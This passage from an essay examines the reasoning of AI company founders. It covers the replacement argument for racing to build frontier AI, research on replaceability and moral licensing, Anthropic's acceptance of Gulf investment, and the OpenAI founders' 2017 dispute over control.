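In general, entry lowers the risk only if *p*(*r* − *n*) is greater than *a*, where *p* is the newcomer's chance of leading, *r* is the rivals' risk, *n* is the newcomer's own risk and *a* is the risk added by competition. In the example, 0.3 × 10 is 3 points, which is less than 4. The founders would need a true risk below about 6.7% to do any good. They can also reach the answer they want by changing one of the other estimates:

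| Change to the original estimates | Risk if they stay out | Risk if they enter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 21% |
| They rate their own risk at 5% | 20% | 19.5% |
| They rate their rivals' risk at 25% | 25% | 24.5% |
| They think competition adds only 2 points | 20% | 19% |
| They expect a 50% chance of leading | 20% | 19% |
| A critic thinks they are no safer than their rivals | 20% | 24% |

Small errors are enough to mislead the founders. If they put their own risk at 8%, their rivals' at 22% and the effect of competition at 3.5 points, they will think that entering lowers the risk from 22% to 21.3%. No estimate is off by more than 2 points, and nobody could detect an error that small in forecasts this uncertain. A critic with a low opinion of the founders can just as easily err in the other direction.

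The newcomer's example might also make its rivals safer, in a race to the top. For entry to break even, their risk would only have to fall from 20% to about 18.6%. Such a modest improvement could well happen, but it is another number that the founders will estimate for themselves.

The argument can also persuade one founder after another. Suppose three newcomers enter in turn, each with a true risk of 10%. Each gains a 30% chance of leading, taken proportionally from everyone already in the race, and adds 4 percentage points of risk through competition. If each rates itself at 5% and everyone else at 20%, each will think it is lowering the risk, while the true total rises to 21%, then 22.9%, then 25.4%. Something like this has happened. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic. After leaving OpenAI, Musk founded xAI and Sutskever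 founded Safe Superintelligence. These companies had various reasons to exist, and the newer ones may be safer than those their founders left, but every new company also gives the next founder another rival to worry about.

Leaving is harder to justify than staying out. Suppose the founders enter, then discover that their true risk is 10% after all. If their departure would undo the extra competition, the risk would fall from 21% to 20%, and they should leave. But if their rivals have already sped up and won't slow down again, leaving would raise the risk to 24%, and they should stay, even though they were wrong to enter. This is a difficulty for any promise to stop, because the replacement argument may give a company that regrets starting a better reason to continue than it had to begin.

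All of these figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but the percentages are not outlandish. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Amodei as putting the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. It contrasts this with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. An engineer could not defend a dangerous bridge by showing that another firm would have built a worse one. Founders reply that they cannot stop the bridge from being built. Anyone who compares a company only with its rivals has already accepted that reply, and will count a 10% risk as an achievement if the rivals' risk is higher.

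### George the chemist

Some philosophers think that a person may refuse to take part in something even when taking part would lead to a better outcome. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support their small children, which strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the work will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

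Utilitarians judge actions by their total consequences, so they seem bound to tell George to take the job, which would leave his family better off and slow the weapons research. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so they would have George abandon one of his deepest convictions because of how a stranger would behave. Williams argued that this attacks George's integrity by separating him from the commitments that make his actions his own.

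A utilitarian can answer that George's integrity matters less than the people the weapons might kill. Many readers will agree, especially if the difference between the two chemists is large. But even someone who thinks George should take the job might not give an AI founder the same advice, because their situations differ. Unlike George, a founder has to guess who would do the work instead. George would also help by working slowly, whereas a founder who wants to lead has to work at least as fast as the rivals. Finally, George needs the salary, but the job brings him no glory and he dreads it, which is some evidence that he hasn't talked himself into it. That evidence is missing for a founder who would gain wealth and influence from the same reasoning.

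Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He was sympathetic to judging actions by their consequences, but he thought people were too quick to say that theirs had none. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred baked beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argued that when many small contributions add up to a harm, each person should count their share of it, even if nobody could notice that share alone.

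The example applies best to the premise about speed. Each AI company, and each researcher within it, can truthfully say that the field would move at almost the same pace without them. If they all leave out their own contribution for this reason, nobody will have counted the acceleration. The example applies less well to a company that would be completely replaced, because then there may be no extra harm to share out. Glover accepted that this can happen, but he wanted people to look first for side effects, such as the example they set for others.

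Side effects can also be a reason to take part. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, cite Boris Johnson, who defended British arms sales to Saudi Arabia as foreign secretary in 2016. He told Parliament that if Britain stopped, other Western countries would step in with fewer scruples and less respect for humanitarian law. Falk and colleagues call this a refined version of the replacement argument and warn that such claims may often be excuses. The race to the top is also a claim about good side effects, but it is more detailed. Amodei says how the effects come about, and outsiders could check whether rivals copied particular practices.

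### What people do when they think they are replaceable

Experiments can test whether being replaceable changes how people behave, though they can't settle whether an AI company should exist. Falk and colleagues gave 124 people, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving a healthy laboratory mouse from being gassed. The choice was real, and 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight. If even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice would die. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and all the groups' mice died. All of the mice in the experiment were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, but the experimenters revealed this only afterwards.

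In a second experiment, 39.7% of people kept €10 for themselves when the alternative was a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In groups where one selfish choice destroyed everyone's donation, 58.3% kept the money. The researchers unexpectedly repeated the task after people in the groups had learned that their restraint had been wasted. Selfish choices in the groups rose by another 12.5 percentage points, but barely changed among people deciding alone.

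Falk and colleagues explain this by suggesting that someone who knows their choice decides the outcome will refuse the money if the harm bothers them more than the money pleases them. If they think there is only a one in ten chance that their choice matters, the harm has to bother them more than ten times as much. Each person who gives in lowers everyone else's chance of making a difference, so people with stronger scruples give in next. About 18% of those who were certain that their choice made no difference still refused, as Williams's George wanted to.

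People greatly overestimated their chance of deciding the outcome, which was actually about 0.2% in the charity groups. Observers with nothing to gain made similar estimates. This suggests that most participants weren't engaged in motivated reasoning, persuading themselves that they were powerless so that they could take the money. They acted on a true belief that others would probably take it, and together they produced a result that many of them would not have chosen alone.

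Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, come closer to showing that the excuse can change beliefs. About 2,400 people in Germany chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as an €85 flight and a €110 train ride from Munich to Paris. Some of them also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. According to the preliminary results, reading this led to more selfish choices, mainly for travel and clothing. It also made people think selfish behaviour was more common and feel less bad about it. A company that tells its staff every week that rivals will build AI anyway may have a similar effect, though the experiment tested only a single message about shopping.

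Researchers disagree about whether a social norm can block the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir ran experiments on people who could act selfishly knowing that a competitor might do so if they didn't. In the 2017 version of their paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, they reported that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act as immoral. Where there was no such norm, people acted more selfishly if someone else could take their place. In the 2023 version, they wrote more cautiously that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

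Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that traders were more likely to break a moral norm when their restraint would make no difference. In their experimental markets, each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. When traders could each make only one trade, so that holding back could prevent some harm, 16% tried to make trades that brought them a tiny profit at a large cost to the charity. The figure was 32% when they could each make three trades, and 83% when any trader could supply the whole market, so that nobody's restraint made a difference. People considered the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they still recognised the norm they were breaking. Traders who were shown information from earlier sessions that made them expect others to trade more also traded more themselves.

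Both results are discouraging for AI companies. No settled norm forbids building a system that its makers think has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Some people consider it reckless and others a public service. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, people are most likely to use the excuse when no such norm exists. If Ziegler and colleagues are right, even a settled norm might not be enough while each company believes another would take its place. But in these experiments, the person who gave in gained money and did no good. None of the experiments tested the claim that matters most to a founder, that the replacement would be worse.

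### The same argument applied to money

In July 2025, *Wired* obtained a message Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he acknowledged that taking their money would enrich "dictators". But he wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more in available capital, and that without that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He said that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that he was "not thrilled" about the downside.

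This is the replacement argument applied to investment. The reasoning is that the money will reach some AI company, a careful company would use it better, and a company that refuses it will fall behind those that accept. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which companies sought ever closer ties with the region. He wrote that Anthropic, having failed to prevent this collectively, was now "stuck with it as an individual company". The American Bazaar reports that he planned to take only what money he could get without conditions, and to "hold firm if they ask" for any.

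The message isn't a simple case of motivated reasoning. Amodei told his staff about the deal's moral drawbacks and didn't pretend that the investors were better than they were. Letting a government profit from AI is also different from letting it control AI, so he could take the money and still consistently argue that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI.

The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic had to stay on the frontier. The rest of the message depends on this assumption, and acting on it keeps Anthropic rich and influential. In a footnote to his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. So Anthropic could have refused the money and accepted less influence over its rivals. Whether that would have been better depends on how much influence it would have lost and how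 much that influence was reducing the danger. Amodei may have had good estimates of both, but the published parts of the message don't include them.

Within weeks, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion, Semafor reported in *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). The Emirati fund MGX, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, later backed a $65 billion round. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic first ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds, then backtracked.

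MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic could not have kept the Emirati government out of frontier AI by refusing its money. This supports Amodei's view that one company's refusal would have achieved little. But OpenAI and xAI could say the same about Anthropic, and each company that accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse.

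## Whether good deeds make later exceptions easier

In his message to staff, Amodei treated the Gulf money as a regrettable exception by a company that otherwise tries to do right. People with a good record may find such exceptions easier to make because their past conduct makes the exceptions feel more acceptable. Psychologists call this proposed effect moral licensing. If it is strong, giving up money or jobs for AI safety may make founders less careful later. But the evidence for moral licensing has weakened a lot since 2015, and several recent experiments found the opposite.

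### Credits and credentials

In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe two ways licensing might work. In the first, called moral credits, a good deed raises people's opinion of themselves above the level at which they feel comfortably moral, so they can do something bad without feeling like a bad person. In the second, called moral credentials, a good deed gives people evidence of their good character, which they use to reinterpret what they do next so that it no longer seems wrong.

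Suppose a founder turns down a lucrative military contract, then releases a model before her staff have finished the safety tests. If she is relying on credits, she thinks the release is slightly wrong but feels she has earned an exception. If she is relying on credentials, she thinks a company as careful as hers wouldn't release a dangerous model, so the unfinished tests can't matter much. Credentials are closer to motivated reasoning because they change what she believes about the release.

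The two theories also make different predictions. Credits should carry over from one area to another, but they shouldn't excuse a blatant wrong of the same kind as the good deed, since that would look hypocritical. Credentials should work only within one area, and only when the second act is ambiguous, so showing that you aren't sexist wouldn't help you excuse stealing. Most disputed decisions at AI companies are ambiguous and concern safety, as the companies' good deeds do, so credentials are the more worrying possibility.

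### The original experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports three experiments on Princeton students. In the first, some students judged whether five statements such as "Most women are not really smart" were right or wrong. Others judged the same statements with "some" instead of "most", which made them harder to reject. A third group saw no statements. All 200 students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to negotiate with building foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant neither and 7 meant much better suited to men.

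Men who had judged the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the "some" statements and 4.6 for men who had seen neither. Women's answers barely differed between the groups. To check whether merely reading sexist statements might have influenced the men, Monin and Miller asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. This did not affect the men's answers about the job.

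In the second experiment, 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The clearly best applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for others. The students then considered either the cement job or a job in a police force whose officers were hostile to Black colleagues. Those whose best applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man or a white person for the second job, averaging 4.8 against 4.4 for the other students. Picking the best applicant is weak evidence that someone is unprejudiced, so Monin and Miller concluded that a very small gesture can give people a lot of moral confidence.

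The third experiment tested whether students were only trying to look good. Some students with credentials gave their second answer to a new experimenter, who supposedly knew nothing about the first. Their answers averaged 4.8, compared with 4.9 for students who dealt with one experimenter throughout and 4.2 for students without credentials. This suggests that credentials reassure people about themselves as well as protecting their reputation. But only 30 students took part, split between three groups, which is far too few to settle the question.

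Monin and Miller thought credentials could help a prejudiced person get away with prejudice, but could also free a fair-minded person to give an honest opinion without fear of being misunderstood, so they didn't assume that the students were bigots. Similarly, a company with a good safety record might feel able to make a sensible exception that a company with a poor record would avoid for fear of criticism. A decision influenced by licensing therefore isn't necessarily wrong.

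### What happened when researchers tried again

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated that people behave worse after a good deed, by 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who had done a good deed would behave worse than one who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

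The studies were small, though, averaging about 81 people. An experiment with two groups of 40 would detect an effect of 0.31 only about 28% of the time, so a literature full of positive results suggests that many null results went unpublished. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for unpublished studies that had failed to find the effect. They used 76 results from a 2017 meta-analysis after correcting errors in it, including an effect of about 0.5 recorded as more than 3. Their first method used the trend for smaller studies to report larger effects. Based on that trend, a study of 64 people would typically report an effect of about 0.29, and a study of 400 people about 0.09. Extending the trend to an infinitely large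 study gave an effect of −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Their second method estimated how much less likely researchers were to publish a result that wasn't statistically significant, and gave a corrected effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first estimate might be too low and the second too high. They concluded that the average effect was probably very small, but that nobody could be certain it was zero.

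Direct repetitions of Monin and Miller's work also found little support for it. A project across many laboratories repeated the first experiment with 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the second experiment online with 932 Americans in *Licensing via Credentials*, a registered report, which means reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. The effect was close to zero when the question was about ethnicity. When it was about gender, people given the chance to hire a woman were then 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations less inclined to favour a man for the next job.

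The strongest evidence against licensing comes from *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), which repeated published experiments chosen at random, rather than famous ones, with two and a half times as many participants. It compared 25 findings with the originals. Licensing appeared in 73% of the findings in the original studies but in only 8% (two findings) in the repetitions, and one of those two was only marginally significant. Of the other repeated findings, 20% of the total showed good deeds leading to more good deeds and 72% showed no clear effect.

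Donnelly and colleagues ran all of their experiments online, which may matter if licensing depends on having an audience. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments that had a total of 21,770 participants. The licensing effect was 0.65 when participants knew that someone was watching them, but only 0.13 when nobody was. Correcting for publication bias reduced these figures to 0.51 and −0.01. Rotella and colleagues suggest that people work hard to earn a good reputation, then relax slightly once they have it, because keeping a reputation takes less effort than building one.

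This could explain why online repetitions fail, and it would make licensing more relevant to AI companies, whose good deeds are often very public. But the figure for observed participants comes from only 11 results with 546 people, and after the correction its margin of error runs from zero to 0.79. The figure also fits poorly with Monin and Miller's third experiment, where changing the audience made almost no difference, though that experiment was even smaller.

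### When one good deed leads to another

Psychologists described the foot-in-the-door effect long before anyone studied licensing: people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In one experiment that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The usual explanation is that people work out what they are like from what they have done, then act accordingly. A founder who delays a product for safety reasons may come to think of herself as someone who does that, and find the next delay easier.

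Ferguson and colleagues combined both kinds of research in one meta-analysis of 217 results from 31,242 people. Good deeds reliably led to licensing only when researchers measured whether people then did something bad, such as cheating (an effect of 0.25), and not when they measured whether people did less good, such as giving less to charity. Good deeds reliably led to more good deeds only in foot-in-the-door experiments, with an effect of 0.44.

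Researchers have several ideas about what decides whether a good deed leads to licensing or consistency. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Gneezy and others in which a good deed led to licensing when it cost people nothing and to consistency when it was costly, possibly because people learn more about who they are from a costly deed. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review by Mullen and Monin, people tend to stay consistent when they connect the deed with their values, and to license themselves when they think concretely about what they have done. Monin and Miller suggested that ambiguity matters too, since a clearly sexist choice would contradict a person's earlier good deed, while an ambiguous choice could be excused by it.

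None of these ideas has strong support. Ferguson and colleagues tested several of them with rough proxies, such as assuming that real actions demand more of people than imagined ones, and concluded that current theories couldn't readily explain their results. They had expected to find licensing when people failed to do good, because failing to help is usually easier to excuse than doing harm, but they found it for harmful acts instead. Rotella and colleagues also found no sign that ambiguity made licensing stronger.

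### Companies and their workers

Laboratory studies of students provide little evidence about how an organisation behaves over several years. Ormiston and Wong (2013) studied large firms instead. They predicted that leaders whose firms had treated workers, customers and communities well would feel entitled to treat some of them badly later, especially if those leaders displayed their morality in public. Nealon, writing for the University of California, Riverside, reported that, as predicted, firms with a better record of responsible conduct were more likely to behave irresponsibly afterwards, particularly when their chief executives tried to project a moral image.

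The second finding seems relevant to AI executives who write essays about responsibility, but Ormiston and Wong could not assign good deeds to firms at random, so the good deeds may not have caused the later misconduct. A firm might do more for its community because it expects to close a factory there next year. Journalists may also watch a firm more closely once it calls itself responsible, and so uncover more of its misconduct.

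People sometimes try to establish their good character before doing something that might look bad. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012), participants who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to establish that they weren't racist. In such cases, people do the good deed because they expect to make an exception later. AI companies also have an obvious use for moral credentials. In an early email, one of OpenAI's founders called the "moral high ground" its biggest tool.

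For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested cause and effect by hiring more than 1,500 people and introducing charitable giving by the employer for some of them. The charity increased the number who shirked their main duties by 24%. An earlier version of the paper, with more than 3,000 workers, reported a 20% increase. According to Quartz, the workers did simple transcription online and received 10% of their pay in advance. Chicago Booth, the business school's magazine, reported that the donations went to UNICEF and that the charity did not significantly affect the quality of people's work, even though more of them cheated.

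List and Momeni's study is the best evidence that licensing can happen in a workplace, though its workers were online, where licensing seems to be weakest. They took some moral comfort from a good deed that their employer had done. Something similar could happen at an AI company whose staff believe they work for the most responsible firm in the industry. An engineer there might skip a tedious check because the company is doing so much good. However, the workers in the study had temporary jobs and little reason to care about their employer, while people who join a company because of its mission may hold themselves to a higher standard. The harm also fell on the employer in the study, whereas a careless engineer might put the public at risk.

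### Anthropic's sacrifices and its critics

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead. He linked to a post on X but gave no amounts or occasions. If the claim is true, these good deeds required sacrifice, and the research on such deeds gives some reason to expect them to strengthen the company's values rather than weaken them.

In the paragraph after this claim, Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development, so the company's record helped him justify continuing to build. But he also wrote that AI companies needed to slow down. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and said that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. A person using past good deeds to excuse a later exception would be unlikely to ask for more restrictions,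 unless the restrictions were less burdensome than they looked.

Earlier that month, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

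Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors to the most advanced model than about safety (Fortune, 2026). According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its policy on when to slow down or strengthen safeguards.

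Anthropic may have given up a lot of money and may have better safeguards than its rivals, and still be building something that no company can yet build safely. A sacrifice shows that a company values something besides money, but it doesn't show that the company's next model is safe.

Still, if a company has repeatedly made large sacrifices for safety, that record gives outsiders some reason to trust its motives when it makes an ambiguous decision. Licensing begins when the record replaces evidence about the decision itself. Suppose Anthropic's leaders had defended the February change by saying that a company as careful as theirs would never weaken a safeguard without good reason. That argument could have been used to defend any change, including a reckless one. In fact, they argued that a company keeping such commitments alone would fall behind its rivals while doing little to reduce the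 overall risk. This is a version of the replacement argument, and people can dispute it without mentioning anyone's character.

### Licensing, steady values or competition

A company may loosen a safeguard because its leaders feel that they have earned it, because they sincerely think that the change serves the same values as before, or because a competitor is catching up. These explanations predict different things:

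| Evidence | Licensing | Steady values | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of exceptions | More often after a sacrifice | After new evidence about the risks | After a rival gains ground |
| Reasons in internal documents | Past sacrifices and the company's good character | Test results and expected harm | Revenue, funding and rivals' release dates |
| Rivals under equal pressure that made no sacrifices | They make fewer exceptions | They make more exceptions | They make about as many |

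An exception that soon follows a sacrifice may be a coincidence. If a company makes an average of four exceptions a year at random, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will fall in the three months after any given sacrifice. A critic could therefore find many good deeds followed by bad ones at almost any large company. To show moral licensing, the critic would need to show that exceptions were more frequent after sacrifices than at other times, and that commercial pressure had not risen in the same months.

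Competition best fits what is publicly known. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a retreat across several companies in July, and quoted Tegmark as saying that firms that had once broadly prohibited military work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now sought it. These companies have different records, so shared commercial pressure explains their common direction more simply than leaders at each company separately feeling they had earned an exception. This isn't conclusive, because several of the companies also began with public-spirited missions that could give their leaders moral confidence. Competition might even give leaders the motive to make an exception while their moral credentials make them comfortable doing so.

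Internal documents could make it easier to tell which explanation is right. If executives justified a rushed release in a memo by listing the company's past sacrifices, that would be good evidence of licensing, especially if they had condemned a rival's rushed release a month earlier. A memo in which they weighed the expected harm the same way for both companies would suggest steady values. Finding neither kind of memo would prove little, since people who feel entitled to an exception may never write down why.

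The same tests apply to the signers of the November statement. A researcher who turned down a well-paid job at an AI company has made a sacrifice too, and might then feel free to repeat an accusation without checking it. Nothing public suggests that the signers did this, and the sacrifice could equally have made them more scrupulous. Because they wanted different things from AI, a single motive is unlikely to explain why they all signed, but it is also harder to tell what each of them meant by "safe".

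## Trusting oneself with control, in experiments and in the OpenAI founders' papers

Outsiders rarely see the internal documents that could show why an AI company's leaders made a decision. OpenAI is an exception because Elon Musk sued it over its change from a nonprofit to a business. The lawsuit revealed emails and private notes from 2017 and 2018, when four of the company's founders were arguing over who should control it. The four were Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who is now OpenAI's president.

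Each founder had to decide how far to trust himself and the others with a technology that he thought could determine the future. Psychologists have tested what people do when they get power over others, and their results suggest what to look for in the founders' papers.

### What leaders take when they can

Corrupt people may be more likely to seek power, so finding corruption among the powerful doesn't prove that power caused it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random. In their first experiment, 162 business students in Switzerland became leaders and divided points worth money between themselves and other students in the room, without anyone knowing who was leading whom.

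By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead take 50 more points, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had three followers rather than one, and some had an extra option of taking 150 more points, which reduced the followers' total by 180. Leaders with one follower and no extra option had a 39% chance of choosing selfishly, compared with 78% for leaders with three followers and the extra option.

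Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used the same design with 149 leaders and got partly different results:

| Leader's position | Selfish choices, Bendahan and colleagues | Selfish choices, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, no extra option | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, no extra option | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, extra option | 59% | 53% |
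| Three followers, extra option | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made selfish choices more common in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. Neither result clearly shows that power changes people. The extra option gave leaders more power, but it also tripled what they could gain, which made selfishness more tempting. Leaders with three followers took the same total from more people, so each follower lost 20 points instead of 60. That may have felt more excusable, as taking a single bean from each bowl did to Glover's bandits.

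Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the situation of a founder who has promised to behave well. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% named the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Each of the 168 leaders then made 15 decisions. After the fifth, 72 of them each received two more followers, and after the tenth, those 72 also received the more lucrative option.

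Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with only 19% of those who gained power. People who scored higher on a personality test of honesty took less at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them once they had more power. The effect of power was stronger in leaders with more testosterone, though 168 people is a small sample for such a finding.

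These leaders broke a rule that they had helped to set. That isn't necessarily motivated reasoning, because they may still have believed that a responsible leader would take less, but wanted the money. To see whether power changed people's thinking, Giurge and colleagues had students consider three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose. The students did this after learning how much power they would have, but before dividing the points. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles such as justice and the common good, scoring about 7 points lower on a measure where the average was 39.

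The dilemmas were unrelated to the payments, so power may have made these leaders' moral thinking more self-centred in general. But the study was small, and the link between their moral thinking and their selfish choices appeared in only some statistical models.

### Feeling in control and feeling unbiased

Leaders can also do harm by overestimating what they control. Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2009) asked some people to think about having power, and in another experiment assigned people to be managers or subordinates. Those who felt powerful thought they could influence outcomes that were beyond their control. This belief helped explain why they were also more optimistic, thought better of themselves and were more ready to act. In 2012, Fast and other colleagues reported that power makes people overconfident.

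The methods behind the 2009 results are weak. Bendahan and colleagues point out that imagining or remembering power isn't the same as having it, and that people may guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. Giurge and colleagues make the same objection to experiments that cast people as managers and subordinates. Bendahan and colleagues think many psychological experiments on power have these problems, so the finding about overconfidence deserves some caution too.

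The Association for Psychological Science's *Power and the Illusion of Control* gives a parallel from business, where chief executives of the largest American companies, who have real power, routinely overestimate how much profit they can make from mergers. But power may not be the cause of their overconfidence, because boards may prefer to appoint confident candidates, and the executives may have been just as confident before they were promoted.

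*The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), by Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, gives a reason to doubt a founder who says she knows about such biases and allows for them. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. Some of them may have been right, but the groups as a whole could not have been.

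In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average read about how bias could have affected those ratings, and still insisted they had been objective. In another study, people explained their test results in ways that flattered them. They recognised this bias in another person's explanation but not in their own.

A founder's confidence that she has corrected for her own bias is therefore weak evidence that she has. The same applies to a critic's confidence that only the founders are biased.

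### Musk's terms for the board

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power, according to OpenAI (2024). Musk agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the notes that Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, sent Musk on August 28 about a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. Their one non-negotiable demand seemed to be that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. Zilis thought they would accept Musk having near-full control at first, if he gave the company enough of his time and that control ended after two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

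On September 13, Musk set out his terms for the board. He would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He said this would change quickly as the board grew to about 12 people, or 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 directors, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the least he was comfortable with.

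But under his terms, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block an appointment. Musk would choose four, so once he had filled those seats, his appointees could limit how quickly his control shrank. He may not have noticed this, since he wrote that he was very tired and didn't want to overcomplicate things. He also accepted that he and the other founders should probably lose a vote if every other director was against them. To reassure the others, he added that in his experience a single board vote almost never decides anything, though if he believed that, it isn't clear why he needed to choose four directors.

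In April 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI was created because the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He also feared what DeepMind would do if it won the race. Eighteen months later, he wanted control of OpenAI for himself, at least to begin with.

This shows that Musk had a stake and believed his own control would be temporary and safe. It's harder to tell whether the stake produced the belief. He judged the same kind of control more kindly in his own hands than in a rival's, as we'd expect from motivated reasoning, but that may also be because he knew his own intentions and could only guess at DeepMind's.

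According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk also gave a reason from experience, saying that he had suffered in the past from not having full control of a company. OpenAI also reports that he wanted a majority of the shares, that he spoke of needing $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published these last claims while fighting him in court, so they warrant more caution than his own emails.

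### "Honest Thoughts"

On September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They wrote that they had realised the day before, as they were about to make their final commitment, that they had made a mistake. They had been "careless" in thinking about what control would mean for the world, and had not seriously considered what would happen if they succeeded because the subject seemed "so hubristic".

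Here, modesty had the same effect as wishful thinking. People who find it presumptuous to imagine that their company will build AGI won't ask who would control it. Brockman and Sutskever had avoided that question, whose answer might have stopped a deal they wanted, rather than misread any evidence about Musk's terms.

Once they asked the question, they argued carefully. Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but during the negotiation he had shown that control was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They therefore feared that he would keep control, whatever he intended at the time. Musk had told them that they would be protected because they could leave. They replied that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on course for AGI, so their threat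 to leave would be weakest when they most needed it.

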